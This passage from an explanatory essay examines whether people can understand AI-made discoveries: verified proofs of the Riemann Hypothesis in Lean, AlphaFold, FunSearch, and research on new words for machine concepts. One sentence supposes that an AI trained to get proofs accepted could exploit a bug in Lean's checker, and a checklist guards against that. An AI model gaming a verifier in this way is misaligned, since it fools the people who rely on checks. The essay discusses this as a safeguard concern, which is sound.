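This is true of the exact score but not always of the decision. Suppose approval takes 50 points. An applicant gets 40 for income and 30 for repaying earlier loans, and the other 98 facts together can take away at most 15. The system will approve the loan whatever those facts are, so the two main facts are a complete reason for the approval. If the other facts could take away 30 points, they could change the decision, and the short explanation would be incomplete. In a real network, where the facts interact, it may be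 difficult to work out which case applies. That has to be investigated for each decision and can't be determined from the number of weights.

Yampolskiy's second premise is that many decisions can't be compressed. The counting argument showed that this is true of random tables, but we can infer little from that about useful discoveries. Yampolskiy adds that an AI that made only explainable decisions would make worse ones. That would follow if the best decision often had no short explanation, but the paper gives no evidence of this.

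The premise that some correct explanations are too long for a person to follow is much stronger. For example, a very long forced mate in chess may contain no idea that would shorten the explanation. This is enough to make the narrower claim plausible.

Two of Yampolskiy's other arguments are weaker. He compares explanations to proofs and cites Gödel's theorem that some true statements can't be proved within a given formal system. That limit doesn't apply when an AI has already found a proof, and Yampolskiy concedes that the comparison may not preserve the meaning of the decisions being explained. He also predicts a barrier at concepts that require an IQ above 250, a score nobody has reached. But IQ ranks people against each other and doesn't measure how difficult an idea is.

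The broader claim fails on Yampolskiy's own example, a chess program that justifies a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. If there are few branches, a strong player can follow the whole line, which fully proves that the move is correct. The proof leaves out how the network came to consider the move, but that is a fact about the machine, and people don't need it to understand the discovery.

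An incomplete explanation can therefore still give understanding, and human explanations are nearly always incomplete. The explanation of the queen sacrifice on g8 left out the pieces on the far side of the board, which was harmless because they could not affect the outcome. If there had been a black bishop on e8, leaving it out would have made the explanation wrong.

Yampolskiy is right that almost understanding something can be very different from understanding it. The difference appears when an omitted detail reverses the answer. How much an explanation can safely leave out also depends on its purpose. A loan officer may need only the two main facts to see why the system approves most applicants. An engineer who wants to know why it wrongly refused a particular applicant may need the facts that the short explanation left out.

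## Can a proof be known to be correct before anyone understands it?

Every step in a complete mathematical proof follows from earlier steps or from axioms, the basic assumptions that mathematicians accept without proof, so the proof leaves out nothing that could reverse the answer. This makes a proof the best possible reason to believe a result, but only for someone who can check it. Since the 1970s, some proofs have been too long for anyone to check by hand.

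The first famous example was the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions always differ. Appel and Haken showed that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. They then used more than a thousand hours of computer time to show that such a map could not contain any of them.

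In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey this proof, meaning read it through and see that it holds. He argued that accepting the theorem meant relying on a kind of experiment. In 1994 the mathematician William Thurston instead attributed the unease to mathematicians' desire to understand why the theorem was true, which they could not learn from a computer's verdict. He thought the unease had little to do with doubt about the theorem.

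Better checking can answer most of Tymoczko's objection, but it does not address Thurston's. Information Age (2026) notes that by 2008 the four-colour theorem had a formal proof in which software could check each step. This left very little room for error but did not make the theorem easier to understand.

### What Lean checks and what it leaves open

Expert readers sometimes fail to settle whether a long proof is correct. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, twelve referees spent four years checking it and were 99% sure it was correct. In 2003 Hales launched a project to have a computer check every step, and it finished in August 2014.

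Mathematicians who want this kind of certainty today mostly use **Lean**, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* that Lean's main attraction is Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that Lean has already checked.

In Lean, a large program expands the author's code into basic logical steps, and a much smaller program, the **kernel**, checks them one by one. For example, to prove that the square of an even number is even, a person might write the number as 2*k* and note that its square, 4*k*², is twice 2*k*². In Lean, the author has to supply 2*k*² and show that doubling it gives the square. The kernel accepts this only if rules already in the library justify it, no matter how obvious the step seems or how persuasive the argument sounds. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who can confirm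 that a company's accounts balance without knowing the business.

Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone writes it in Lean with a definition of "prime" that mistakenly includes every odd number, the statement becomes trivial, because any even number is 1 plus an odd number. The kernel will accept the proof, which is valid but does not prove Goldbach's conjecture.

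In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warns readers of his blog that AI-generated Lean code needs further tests before anyone relies on it. The tests come down to four questions:

- Is the formal statement the right one?
- Does Lean process all the code without errors?
- Does the code prove exactly that statement?
- Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean?

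In August 2026, Lean's developers described a bug that could have let Lean accept a false proof. An AI system trained to get proofs accepted might well find such a bug before people do.

Programs can answer the last three questions, but the first needs a mathematician's judgement. That question concerns the statement, which may be one line long even if the proof has millions. People can therefore know that a proof is correct without following the argument, provided they understand what it claims and have good reason to trust the checkers.

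Usually, people had understood a proof long before a computer checked it. For example, Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an internal model at the AI company Anthropic completed a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, following a written account of the proof from 1995. Number theorists had been teaching that proof for about thirty years, so the Lean version added only assurance that it was correct. Several other AI proofs of 2026 were checked by computer before people understood them.

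### The AI proofs of May to October 2026

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a language model had resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but arranging them as two unit equilateral triangles that share a side gives five. Understanding AI describes this as the first time a language model had settled a somewhat famous open problem.

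OpenAI's next announcement, on 8 September, concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, OpenAI said its agents had resolved a version in which an outside force acts on the fluid.

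Hours earlier, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had posted related results obtained with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Lean had checked the proofs of the three results Buckmaster made public, and that he held back another because its computer check had not finished.

OpenAI released a paper and Lean code for its Navier–Stokes proof. People who wanted to learn from the proof turned to the paper, but in October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two do not match. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution. OpenAI said its models may have produced two different proofs.

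Lean checked only the argument in the code, so the result would be safe even if the paper's explanation were unreliable. An error in the paper's argument could have gone unnoticed, and someone who studies the paper might learn a different argument from the one Lean accepted.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced largely by a model it had not made public. Melissa Lee, who wrote the Information Age article, says a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among them. He told her that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin because it was so hard to follow.

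About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena. OpenAI soon retracted three of the manuscripts without code because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that Lean would have caught. But theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes Buzzard's count that the code did not even state the paper's main theorem for about 38 of the 290 theorems released with code, roughly one in eight. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard adds that OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more than that. A reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

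OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October and released the model's output for two of them. The third was a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI kept this proof private while a committee of five physicists considered it, so outsiders had even less evidence than before, with only OpenAI's testimony that the result was true.

Three days later, mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting were excited about these advances but criticized how the companies released them. Hindustan Times reports complaints about secrecy and papers that people can hardly understand. Buzzard told the meeting that the companies were doing only one part of the job.

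Turning more mathematics into Lean code would not necessarily help. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports a large, coordinated effort but warns that a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. The warning makes sense if mathematicians are to build on the code, because a definition can pass every check and still be awkward to use or hard to connect with the rest of the library.

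### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which starts as a sum:

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

If *s* is 2, the total is about 1.645. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) explains that the same function can be written as a product with one factor for each prime number, so its behaviour carries information about the primes. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, and ask where it equals zero. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all those other points have a real part of exactly ½. If he was right, the primes are spread along the number line about as evenly as they could be.

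An earlier AI result about these zeros shows that people can sometimes understand a machine's proof quickly. According to Anthropic, its AI model Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but proved a weaker result in the attempt. In August, Alpöge and Ralph Furman published that result, which states that more than two-thirds of the zeros lie on Riemann's line and are "simple", meaning that the function does not merely touch zero there. They had examined Claude's work to understand how it related to earlier research, and another employee worked with Claude to produce a Lean version.

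*Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites a new proof of the same result by Lamzouri in September and an improvement to 67.35% by Knausgård in October. People with a written paper to read were working on the result within weeks, though a new proof doesn't show that its author had understood Claude's argument, since it may follow another route.

On 20 November, Alpöge announced in a four-page note on his website that he and Claude had proved the full hypothesis. Their proof also covers the generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which makes a similar claim about a larger family of functions. Alpöge released this proof only as Lean code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines.

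Alpöge had worked on the problem with Claude for about six weeks. Hindustan Times quotes him saying that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He had chosen the general approach but acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He based his description of those parts on a machine-written summary and warned that it "might make zero sense".

The person who announced the proof only partly understood it and relied on Lean for the rest. This is unusual, but it isn't obviously worse than a large human collaboration in which each author trusts the others' sections, although there each section has at least one author who can explain it.

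Many news reports repeated Alpöge's remark that a written version of the proof had reached more than 250,000 pages, which he later said was a joke. Business Standard reports that he apologised for the confusion and admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts the real figure at 60,000 pages, but Alpöge published no written proof. In December, MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) still gave the larger figure as fact.

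### How the proof passed in a day

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They answered Buzzard's four questions in order.

The first was the easiest, because the formal statement already existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier, and experts had reviewed it. In words, the statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. Excluding 1 is typical of the care that such statements need. The zeta function has no finite value there, but a function in Lean has to return something for every input, so whoever writes a formal statement must make sure that an arbitrary value doesn't change its meaning.

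The sentence is correct only if ζ is also defined correctly. Loeffler and Stoll had used their definitions to prove a known theorem about primes, and that proof would probably have failed if the definitions were wrong. Alpöge and Claude had no influence over any of this, so they could not have made the sentence easier to prove.

To answer the second question, dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. For the third, two comparison tools showed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matches the one in Mathlib. For the fourth, several kernels written in different programming languages checked the exported proof. Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out a hidden assumption that the hypothesis is true. One of the kernels he used checked 1,484,729 definitions and results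 without an error.

HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that when Andrew Sutherland checked the proof at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one kernel accepted it in about 28 minutes and another in just over three minutes. A third reached a limit on the number of computing steps in five of the files, and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time. This overlooks the possibility of a flaw in Lean's logic itself, which every faithful kernel would share. According to the joint statement, however, two of the kernels come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false result, as long as set theory is sound. Nearly all of mathematics assumes that set theory is sound, so anyone who doubts the proof on these grounds should also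 doubt most other theorems.

Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil drew attention to a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI assistance. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier, and they were still working through it in late November. A human author can explain what each part of such a draft is for, but nobody yet knows whether the whole is correct. Alpöge's proof, by contrast, was known to be correct before anyone could explain what its parts were for.

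The mathematician Kit Yates suggests in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) that the proof might be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. Like AlphaGo's move, the proof came sooner than anyone expected, and the reasons behind it were hard to see. But players could never verify that the move was the best one available, whereas dozens of people verified the proof within a day.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

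On 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a much shorter Lean proof of the same theorems, which they produced with Claude. It comes in a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day, and six kernels accepted it.

Reading time gives a rough measure of how large the change was. A person who read one line every ten seconds, 40 hours a week for 50 weeks a year, would read 720,000 lines a year.

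| Version | Lines | Hours | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17,374,215 | 48,262 | about 24 years |
| Readable rewrite | about 300,000 | 833 | about 21 weeks |
| Compact rewrite | about 76,000 | 211 | a little over 5 weeks |

Shortening the proof cut the time a person would need to read it from most of a career to just over a month, without changing the theorems. The original length was therefore a poor measure of how hard the ideas were. Most of it came from the way Alpöge and Claude had written the code, as his comment about garbage suggests. Nobody knows how much further the proof can shrink. In principle, a computer could check every shorter candidate, but there are far too many to try.

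Another project shows how poorly lines of code measure mathematics. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company Axiom Math turned about 7,654 pages of human mathematics into about 16 million lines of Lean, or about 2,090 lines per page. At that rate, Alpöge's original code would correspond to about 8,300 pages and the compact edition to only 36, even though they prove the same theorems.

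Shortening a proof does not necessarily make it easier to understand. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, presumably because clear code takes more space. Ten seconds is enough to read a line but often not enough to see why the author needed it. A reader could spend five weeks confirming every line of the compact edition, which the kernel already does faster and with fewer mistakes, and still not know the proof's main idea.

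### How much of the proof can people explain?

People can already explain the general strategy. Alpöge built on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method relies on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Hindustan Times reports that Alpöge replaced this technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

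Root.cz describes one of the central ideas as a tension between how divisible certain objects are and how large they can be. For example, a whole number divisible by 1,024 is either zero or at least 1,024 in size, so showing that its size is less than 1,024 proves that it is zero, without calculating it. The real argument applies this kind of reasoning to far more complicated objects and obtains bounds instead of an exact zero.

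Rubinstein has written a longer guide with the help of three AI systems. The first version, from 21 November, had 164 pages, and the second, a day later, had 265. The guide derives the Riemann Hypothesis from two estimates, which it proves, and one main inequality, which limits the size of a weighted sum over powers of primes. It does not prove this inequality but reduces it to thirteen hypotheses, stated in ordinary mathematical terms, none of which it proves outright.

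On its own, the guide shows only that the Riemann Hypothesis is true if those thirteen hypotheses are. Its author can rely on Lean for the truth of the inequality, so the gap is in the explanation, not in the grounds for believing the result. The thirteen hypotheses are still useful because they divide the missing explanation into parts that different people can work on.

On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a much shorter account called *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*. According to MeteoWeb, this six-page note explains why an inequality about primes would imply the hypothesis. It uses a weighted sum sampled only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). The sample at *j*⁴ has a weight of 4*j*³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so it represents the numbers in between. At *j* = 100, the weight is 4,000,000 and the distance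 is 4,060,401.

If the zeta function had a zero off Riemann's line, other than the negative even numbers, this sum would sometimes exceed a certain limit. Proving that it never does therefore rules out such a zero. Holtz proves this link using only results published before 20 November, but relies on the Lean proof for the inequality itself. She had Sernau's shorter version, so shortening the code was evidently not enough to make its hardest part explainable in a few pages.

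Her note is a little like a chess lesson that explains why capturing the rook wins a queen against rook endgame, but relies on the endgame table to show that the queen can always force the capture. The player learns something true and useful, but not why the capture is always possible, which is the hard part.

Other written accounts are more detailed. Root.cz mentions two, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, both written with substantial help from AI. By the end of November, no independent person had reviewed either in full. An explanation that nobody has checked can contain errors even if Lean has verified the proof it describes, as the mismatch in the Navier–Stokes paper showed.

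Mathematicians and companies began using the result before it was fully explained. *Sharp tails for arguments of Dirichlet L-functions* (November 2026) cites the Lean theorems and Sutherland's verification files. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that a correct proof would also confirm many results that had been proved only by assuming the hypothesis. Mathematicians can drop that assumption without knowing how the proof works.

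On 29 November, Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to another family of zeta functions. Its Lean code compiles but assumes three results from the literature as extra axioms, and at the end of November somebody still had to check that these matched the published theorems. Machines may be able to do part of the work of building on this result before people understand the original proof, although building on a result is normally a sign of understanding it.

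In early December, mathematicians accepted that the hypothesis was true but were still trying to find out why. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) cites the Oxford mathematician James Maynard's remark that no human yet fully understood the proof. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for solving the problem, had not decided whether to award it to Alpöge. Its president, Martin Bridson, noted that the prize rules date from "a pre-AI era". The rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. A computer check meets none of these requirements directly, though it makes acceptance much more likely.

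### What do people lose when the answer comes first?

In September, winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, criticised AI companies for racing to solve mathematical problems. Vedomosti's *FT*, a summary of a *Financial Times* article, reports their argument that ideas conceived by AI will never fully come alive unless trained mathematicians develop them and connect them to the rest of mathematics. They feared that the companies' approach could stop mathematicians from passing knowledge to each other.

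The same article gives the example of Dongryul Kim, an early-career number theorist in London, who discovered in October that a proof from OpenAI settled something he needed for his research. It simplified his work, and he was glad to have the problem solved, but the proof did not make clear why the result held. He said he did not know whether anyone understood it even now. Kim also had less reason to look for the result himself, which is how a young mathematician would normally have come to understand the area.

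Maynard told the BBC that he was "super excited" about the Riemann proof but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. Thurston would probably have recognised this reaction. Mathematicians had expected for decades that the hypothesis was true, so they learned little from the verdict alone. Terence Tao said in March that mathematicians valued the problem partly because they expected a solution to require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If the proof contains such a connection, people will get most of its value only once they can explain it.

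The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy is more positive. AI helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and he said he would otherwise probably have died without knowing the answer. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, who supervises Kim, considers the Riemann proof largely a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people had built. If she is right, much of the machine's contribution may be combining ideas that specialists already understand separately, which should make the proof easier to learn than a wholly unfamiliar theory. But she also insists that people need to know why a result is true, and she worries about AI companies gaining too much control over mathematics.

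An early answer can also help people find an explanation. They know they aren't trying to explain a false statement, and a Lean proof gives them a complete argument to search for ideas. Within two weeks, the Riemann proof had inspired a six-page strategy. Before November, nobody could have been confident that the inequality in Holtz's note was true.

But this example may be too favourable. The Riemann Hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics, so plenty of skilled people were willing to drop other work to study the proof. Few of the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release will attract as much attention. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, observed that the companies had been choosing harder and harder problems to show what their models could do, as Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) reports. A verified answer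 is enough for that, so explaining it may fall to mathematicians who did not choose the problem and will get little credit for solving it.

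## In what form can an AI hand over what it knows?

The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis reached people as Lean code, and AlphaZero's chess ideas reached grandmasters as solved puzzles. Other AI discoveries have come as bare predictions, hints about where to look, or short programs. Since 2025, researchers have also proposed having language models teach their own concepts in conversation, coining words where existing ones don't fit. These forms differ in how much work they leave to the people who receive them.

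### Predictions and designs

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. DeepMind's neural network AlphaFold 2 predicts this shape from the order of the amino acids. King notes that the AlphaFold database has predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, and that AlphaFold 3 also predicts how proteins fit together with other kinds of molecules.

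AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a structure it predicts. The scores give a biologist some grounds for believing the prediction, but they don't explain why the chain folds that way. King considers this typical of predictive systems. People choose the problem, the training data and the measure of success, and the system can score very well on that measure without forming any explanatory hypothesis.

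A prediction can still help people explain something else. In *A conserved fertilization complex bridges sperm and egg in vertebrates*, Deneke, Blaha and colleagues (2024) used a version of AlphaFold to look for partners of two proteins that sperm need to fertilise an egg. It predicted that a third protein joins them, and experiments showed that male zebrafish and mice need this protein to be fertile. The biologists learned more about how fertilisation works, but not about why proteins fold as they do.

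The diabetes drug metformin, an example in Carter's *The Legibility Problem* (2026), suggests that people can use a discovery they only partly understand. Millions of people have taken metformin over about 70 years, and scientists still do not fully understand how it works. Doctors needed to know that it was safe and effective, which they could learn from trials. Carter nonetheless worries that people will be unable to use discoveries they can't interpret.

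A design can be easier to explain than a prediction, because people can examine its parts. Gravitational-wave detectors split a laser beam, send the two halves down long arms and compare the light that returns. A passing wave changes the arms' lengths by far less than the width of a proton. *Digital Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2025) describes a program that searches for better layouts. The program starts with a large arrangement of lasers, mirrors and other parts and repeatedly adjusts their settings to improve simulated sensitivity. In simulation, the best designs could observe up to 50 times as much of the universe as the human design used for comparison.

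Some of the layouts looked senseless at first. In 2025, Anil Ananthaswamy reported in Quanta Magazine that physicists needed months to understand one that sends the light around an extra three-kilometre ring before it reaches the sensor. They concluded that the ring probably reduces quantum noise by a principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in practice.

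The physicists could find this explanation because they already knew the laws the simulation follows. They could remove a mirror, run the simulation again and see what changed, much as a Go player can add a stone and get a new evaluation from the program. The idea behind the ring was also an old one used in an unexpected place, like several of AlphaZero's chess plans. Nobody has yet built one of these detectors, so the evidence that they work depends on the simulation being accurate.

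### A hint about where to look

An AI system can also tell people which facts matter and leave the rest to them. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) used this approach on knots, which mathematicians picture as closed loops of string. To tell knots apart, mathematicians calculate numbers that stay the same however the string moves, as long as nobody cuts it. Some of these numbers describe the geometry of the space around the knot. Another, the signature, comes from algebra. The mathematicians on the team suspected the two kinds were related but didn't know how.

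The team trained a neural network to predict the signature from the geometric numbers. It did much better than chance, so there had to be some relationship. To find out which of the geometric numbers it depended on, they used attribution, which measures how much the network's error changes when one input changes slightly:

importance of input *i* = average of |∂*L* / ∂*x*ᵢ| over many knots

Here *L* is the error and *x*ᵢ is the input. Three inputs stood out. The mathematicians combined them into a single new quantity, which they called the slope, and guessed that it is always close to twice the signature, with a gap limited by the knot's volume. The guess fitted several large collections of knots but was false, as they found by constructing counterexamples. They then proved a corrected version:

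|2 × signature − slope| ≤ *c* × volume / *r*³

The number *c* is the same for every knot, and *r*, the injectivity radius, measures how narrow the space around the knot is at its narrowest point.

People understood this theorem as soon as it existed, because they had proved it themselves. The network provided evidence that a relationship existed, and attribution gave them a short list of relevant inputs. They still had to find the formula and the proof, and their first guess was false. Attribution can also rank only the inputs that people think to supply. If the signature had depended on a property of knots that nobody had defined, the network might have predicted badly, or it might have reconstructed the property from many inputs. In either case, the ranking would have been of little help.

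### A program that people can read

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, delivered its discoveries as computer programs. A language model wrote many short programs, an automatic test scored what each produced, and the best programs went back to the model as examples to improve on.

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch's best-known result, which concerns a problem familiar from the card game Set. Each card has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. Mathematicians call a collection of cards that contains no set a cap set, and they study how large one can be when the cards have more features. With four features, the largest cap set has 20 cards. With eight,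 the largest known had 496 cards until FunSearch found one with 512.

A list of those 512 cards would prove the result but would look like 4,096 arbitrary digits. A short program that generates the list has to use whatever pattern the list contains, so a reader has a chance of seeing the pattern. Researchers found such a pattern in a program for a related collection, which mathematicians use to build very large cap sets. They noticed that the program treated the twelve positions as four groups of three, and that rotating the positions within a group left the collection unchanged.

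They then searched only collections with this symmetry, which left far fewer possibilities to examine, and found larger collections. This let them show that the largest cap set grows in the long run by a factor of at least 2.2202 for each added feature, up from 2.2180. The gain is tiny, but the researchers had learned something from the program that they could state and build on, which is a better sign of understanding than the record of 512 cards.

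Readable code doesn't always explain the discovery it leads to. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that their system, the successor to FunSearch, found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. The program that AlphaEvolve wrote was a search procedure, and the method was a collection of numbers that the procedure found. Someone who read the code would learn how to look for such methods, but not why 48 multiplications are enough.

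Researchers can learn more by asking an AI for a program that constructs mathematical objects of every size than by asking for the best object of one size. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used both approaches when they tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. A program that works at every size can't rely on a stored list of good answers, and some of these programs contained a general formula that people could recognise and try to prove.

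### New words for machine concepts

Attribution and readable code both express a discovery in terms people already have. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that existing terms won't be enough, because machines' concepts differ from ours. They propose coining new words for machine concepts, as people do for their own. For example, anyone who knows the word "doomscrolling" can discuss the habit without describing it every time.

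They give several reasons for coining new words. People can combine words freely, so a new one is immediately useful in many sentences. Words also tend to settle at a practical level of detail. People would rarely need a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. Familiar labels can also mislead. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". The label encourages people to assume that the unit measures exactly what they mean by sentiment, which nobody has established. A made-up name would remind them that they still have to find out what the unit measures.

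One objection is that existing words can describe anything, if the description is long enough. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that this may be true, but reply that long descriptions are too unwieldy to think and talk with. Even so, if a new word only abbreviates a description, a learner still needs the description, or plenty of examples, before the word means anything. The three acknowledge that referring to a concept is different from understanding it. In chess, the name "third-rank defence" was useful because John Nunn had already worked out what the positions had in common. The grandmasters would not have learned what linked AlphaZero's bishop and queen puzzles just from being given a name for the concept behind them.

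Another objection is that models trained on more human data will come to share human concepts, which would close the gap without new words. The reply is that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap, since they can do things people can't. That seems right if the extra ability comes from unfamiliar concepts, but not if it comes from applying familiar ones faster or to more cases.

A language model represents every word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers, called an embedding. To teach the model a new word, the researchers give the word its own embedding and write prompts that contain it, such as a question followed by a request for the kind of answer the word describes. For each prompt they supply one answer that shows the concept and one that doesn't. Training adjusts only the new embedding, until the model favours the first kind of answer, so the model behaves exactly as before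 when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

In the first tests, two of the three new words conveyed ideas from people to a language model. One stood for variety. Gemma, a small language model from Google, nearly always picked 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time. Adding the new word to the prompt made its guesses far more varied.

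The third word was meant to carry a concept in the other direction, from Gemma to the researchers. Gemma rated its own answers, and the researchers trained a word for the ones it rated highly. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, the answer was effusive. When they asked for one that was extremely not good, Gemma refused to give a recipe. On average, it rated the two kinds of answer 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. The researchers learned that Gemma gives higher ratings to rich language and lower ratings to refusals. This is useful to know, but it only describes what Gemma rates highly, and ordinary English can express it without a new word.

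### Can the model say what a new word means?

A later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), trained new words for seven styles of answer and then asked Gemma to define them. The training examples showed the styles but never described them. To check a definition, the team put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way, a method they call plug-in evaluation.

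The table shows how far each version moved Gemma's answers from its normal style toward the style of the training examples. At 100%, the answers show that style as strongly as the examples did.

| Style of answer | New word | Gemma's description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
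| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusing | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Most of the descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves. The clear exception was the habit of saying "like", which the description mostly failed to reproduce. Even if nobody had known what the word for this habit stood for, people could have told from the low score that the description left something out.

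A high score is harder to interpret, because it shows only that the description works on a machine. When the team asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, one of its suggestions was "lack". Asking Gemma to "give me a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. A person would have no idea what the request meant. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms.

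Gemma's account of the word for wrong answers has a similar problem. It describes truncated sentences, missing words and a refusal to engage with the question, but the examples were intentionally incorrect answers. Someone who read this account would expect broken answers and might not watch for fluent false ones. Such a description can still score well, because an answer with half its words missing is also likely to count as wrong.

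Plug-in evaluation therefore tests transfer to machines, and it can't replace a test of transfer to people. The task in these experiments was also easier because people had chosen all seven styles and already had words for them. The team did train one word for a machine's own standard, answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign higher probability. People can use that word to request such answers, which a few examples in the prompt generally failed to produce, but they may still not know what the answers have in common.

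### Learning by conversation

A tutor can find out what a particular pupil has misunderstood, while a definition is worded the same for every reader. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that language models teach people the way a tutor does. In **agentic interpretability**, the model takes the initiative in a conversation, builds a picture of what the person knows, and uses it to help the person understand the model. Most other interpretability research treats the network as an object to examine.

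The paper describes a hypothetical version of AlphaZero built on a language model. This system might discover that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It could then introduce a new concept under a label such as "super_chess_37", design puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone, and answer questions along the way, which the grandmasters' lessons did not allow.

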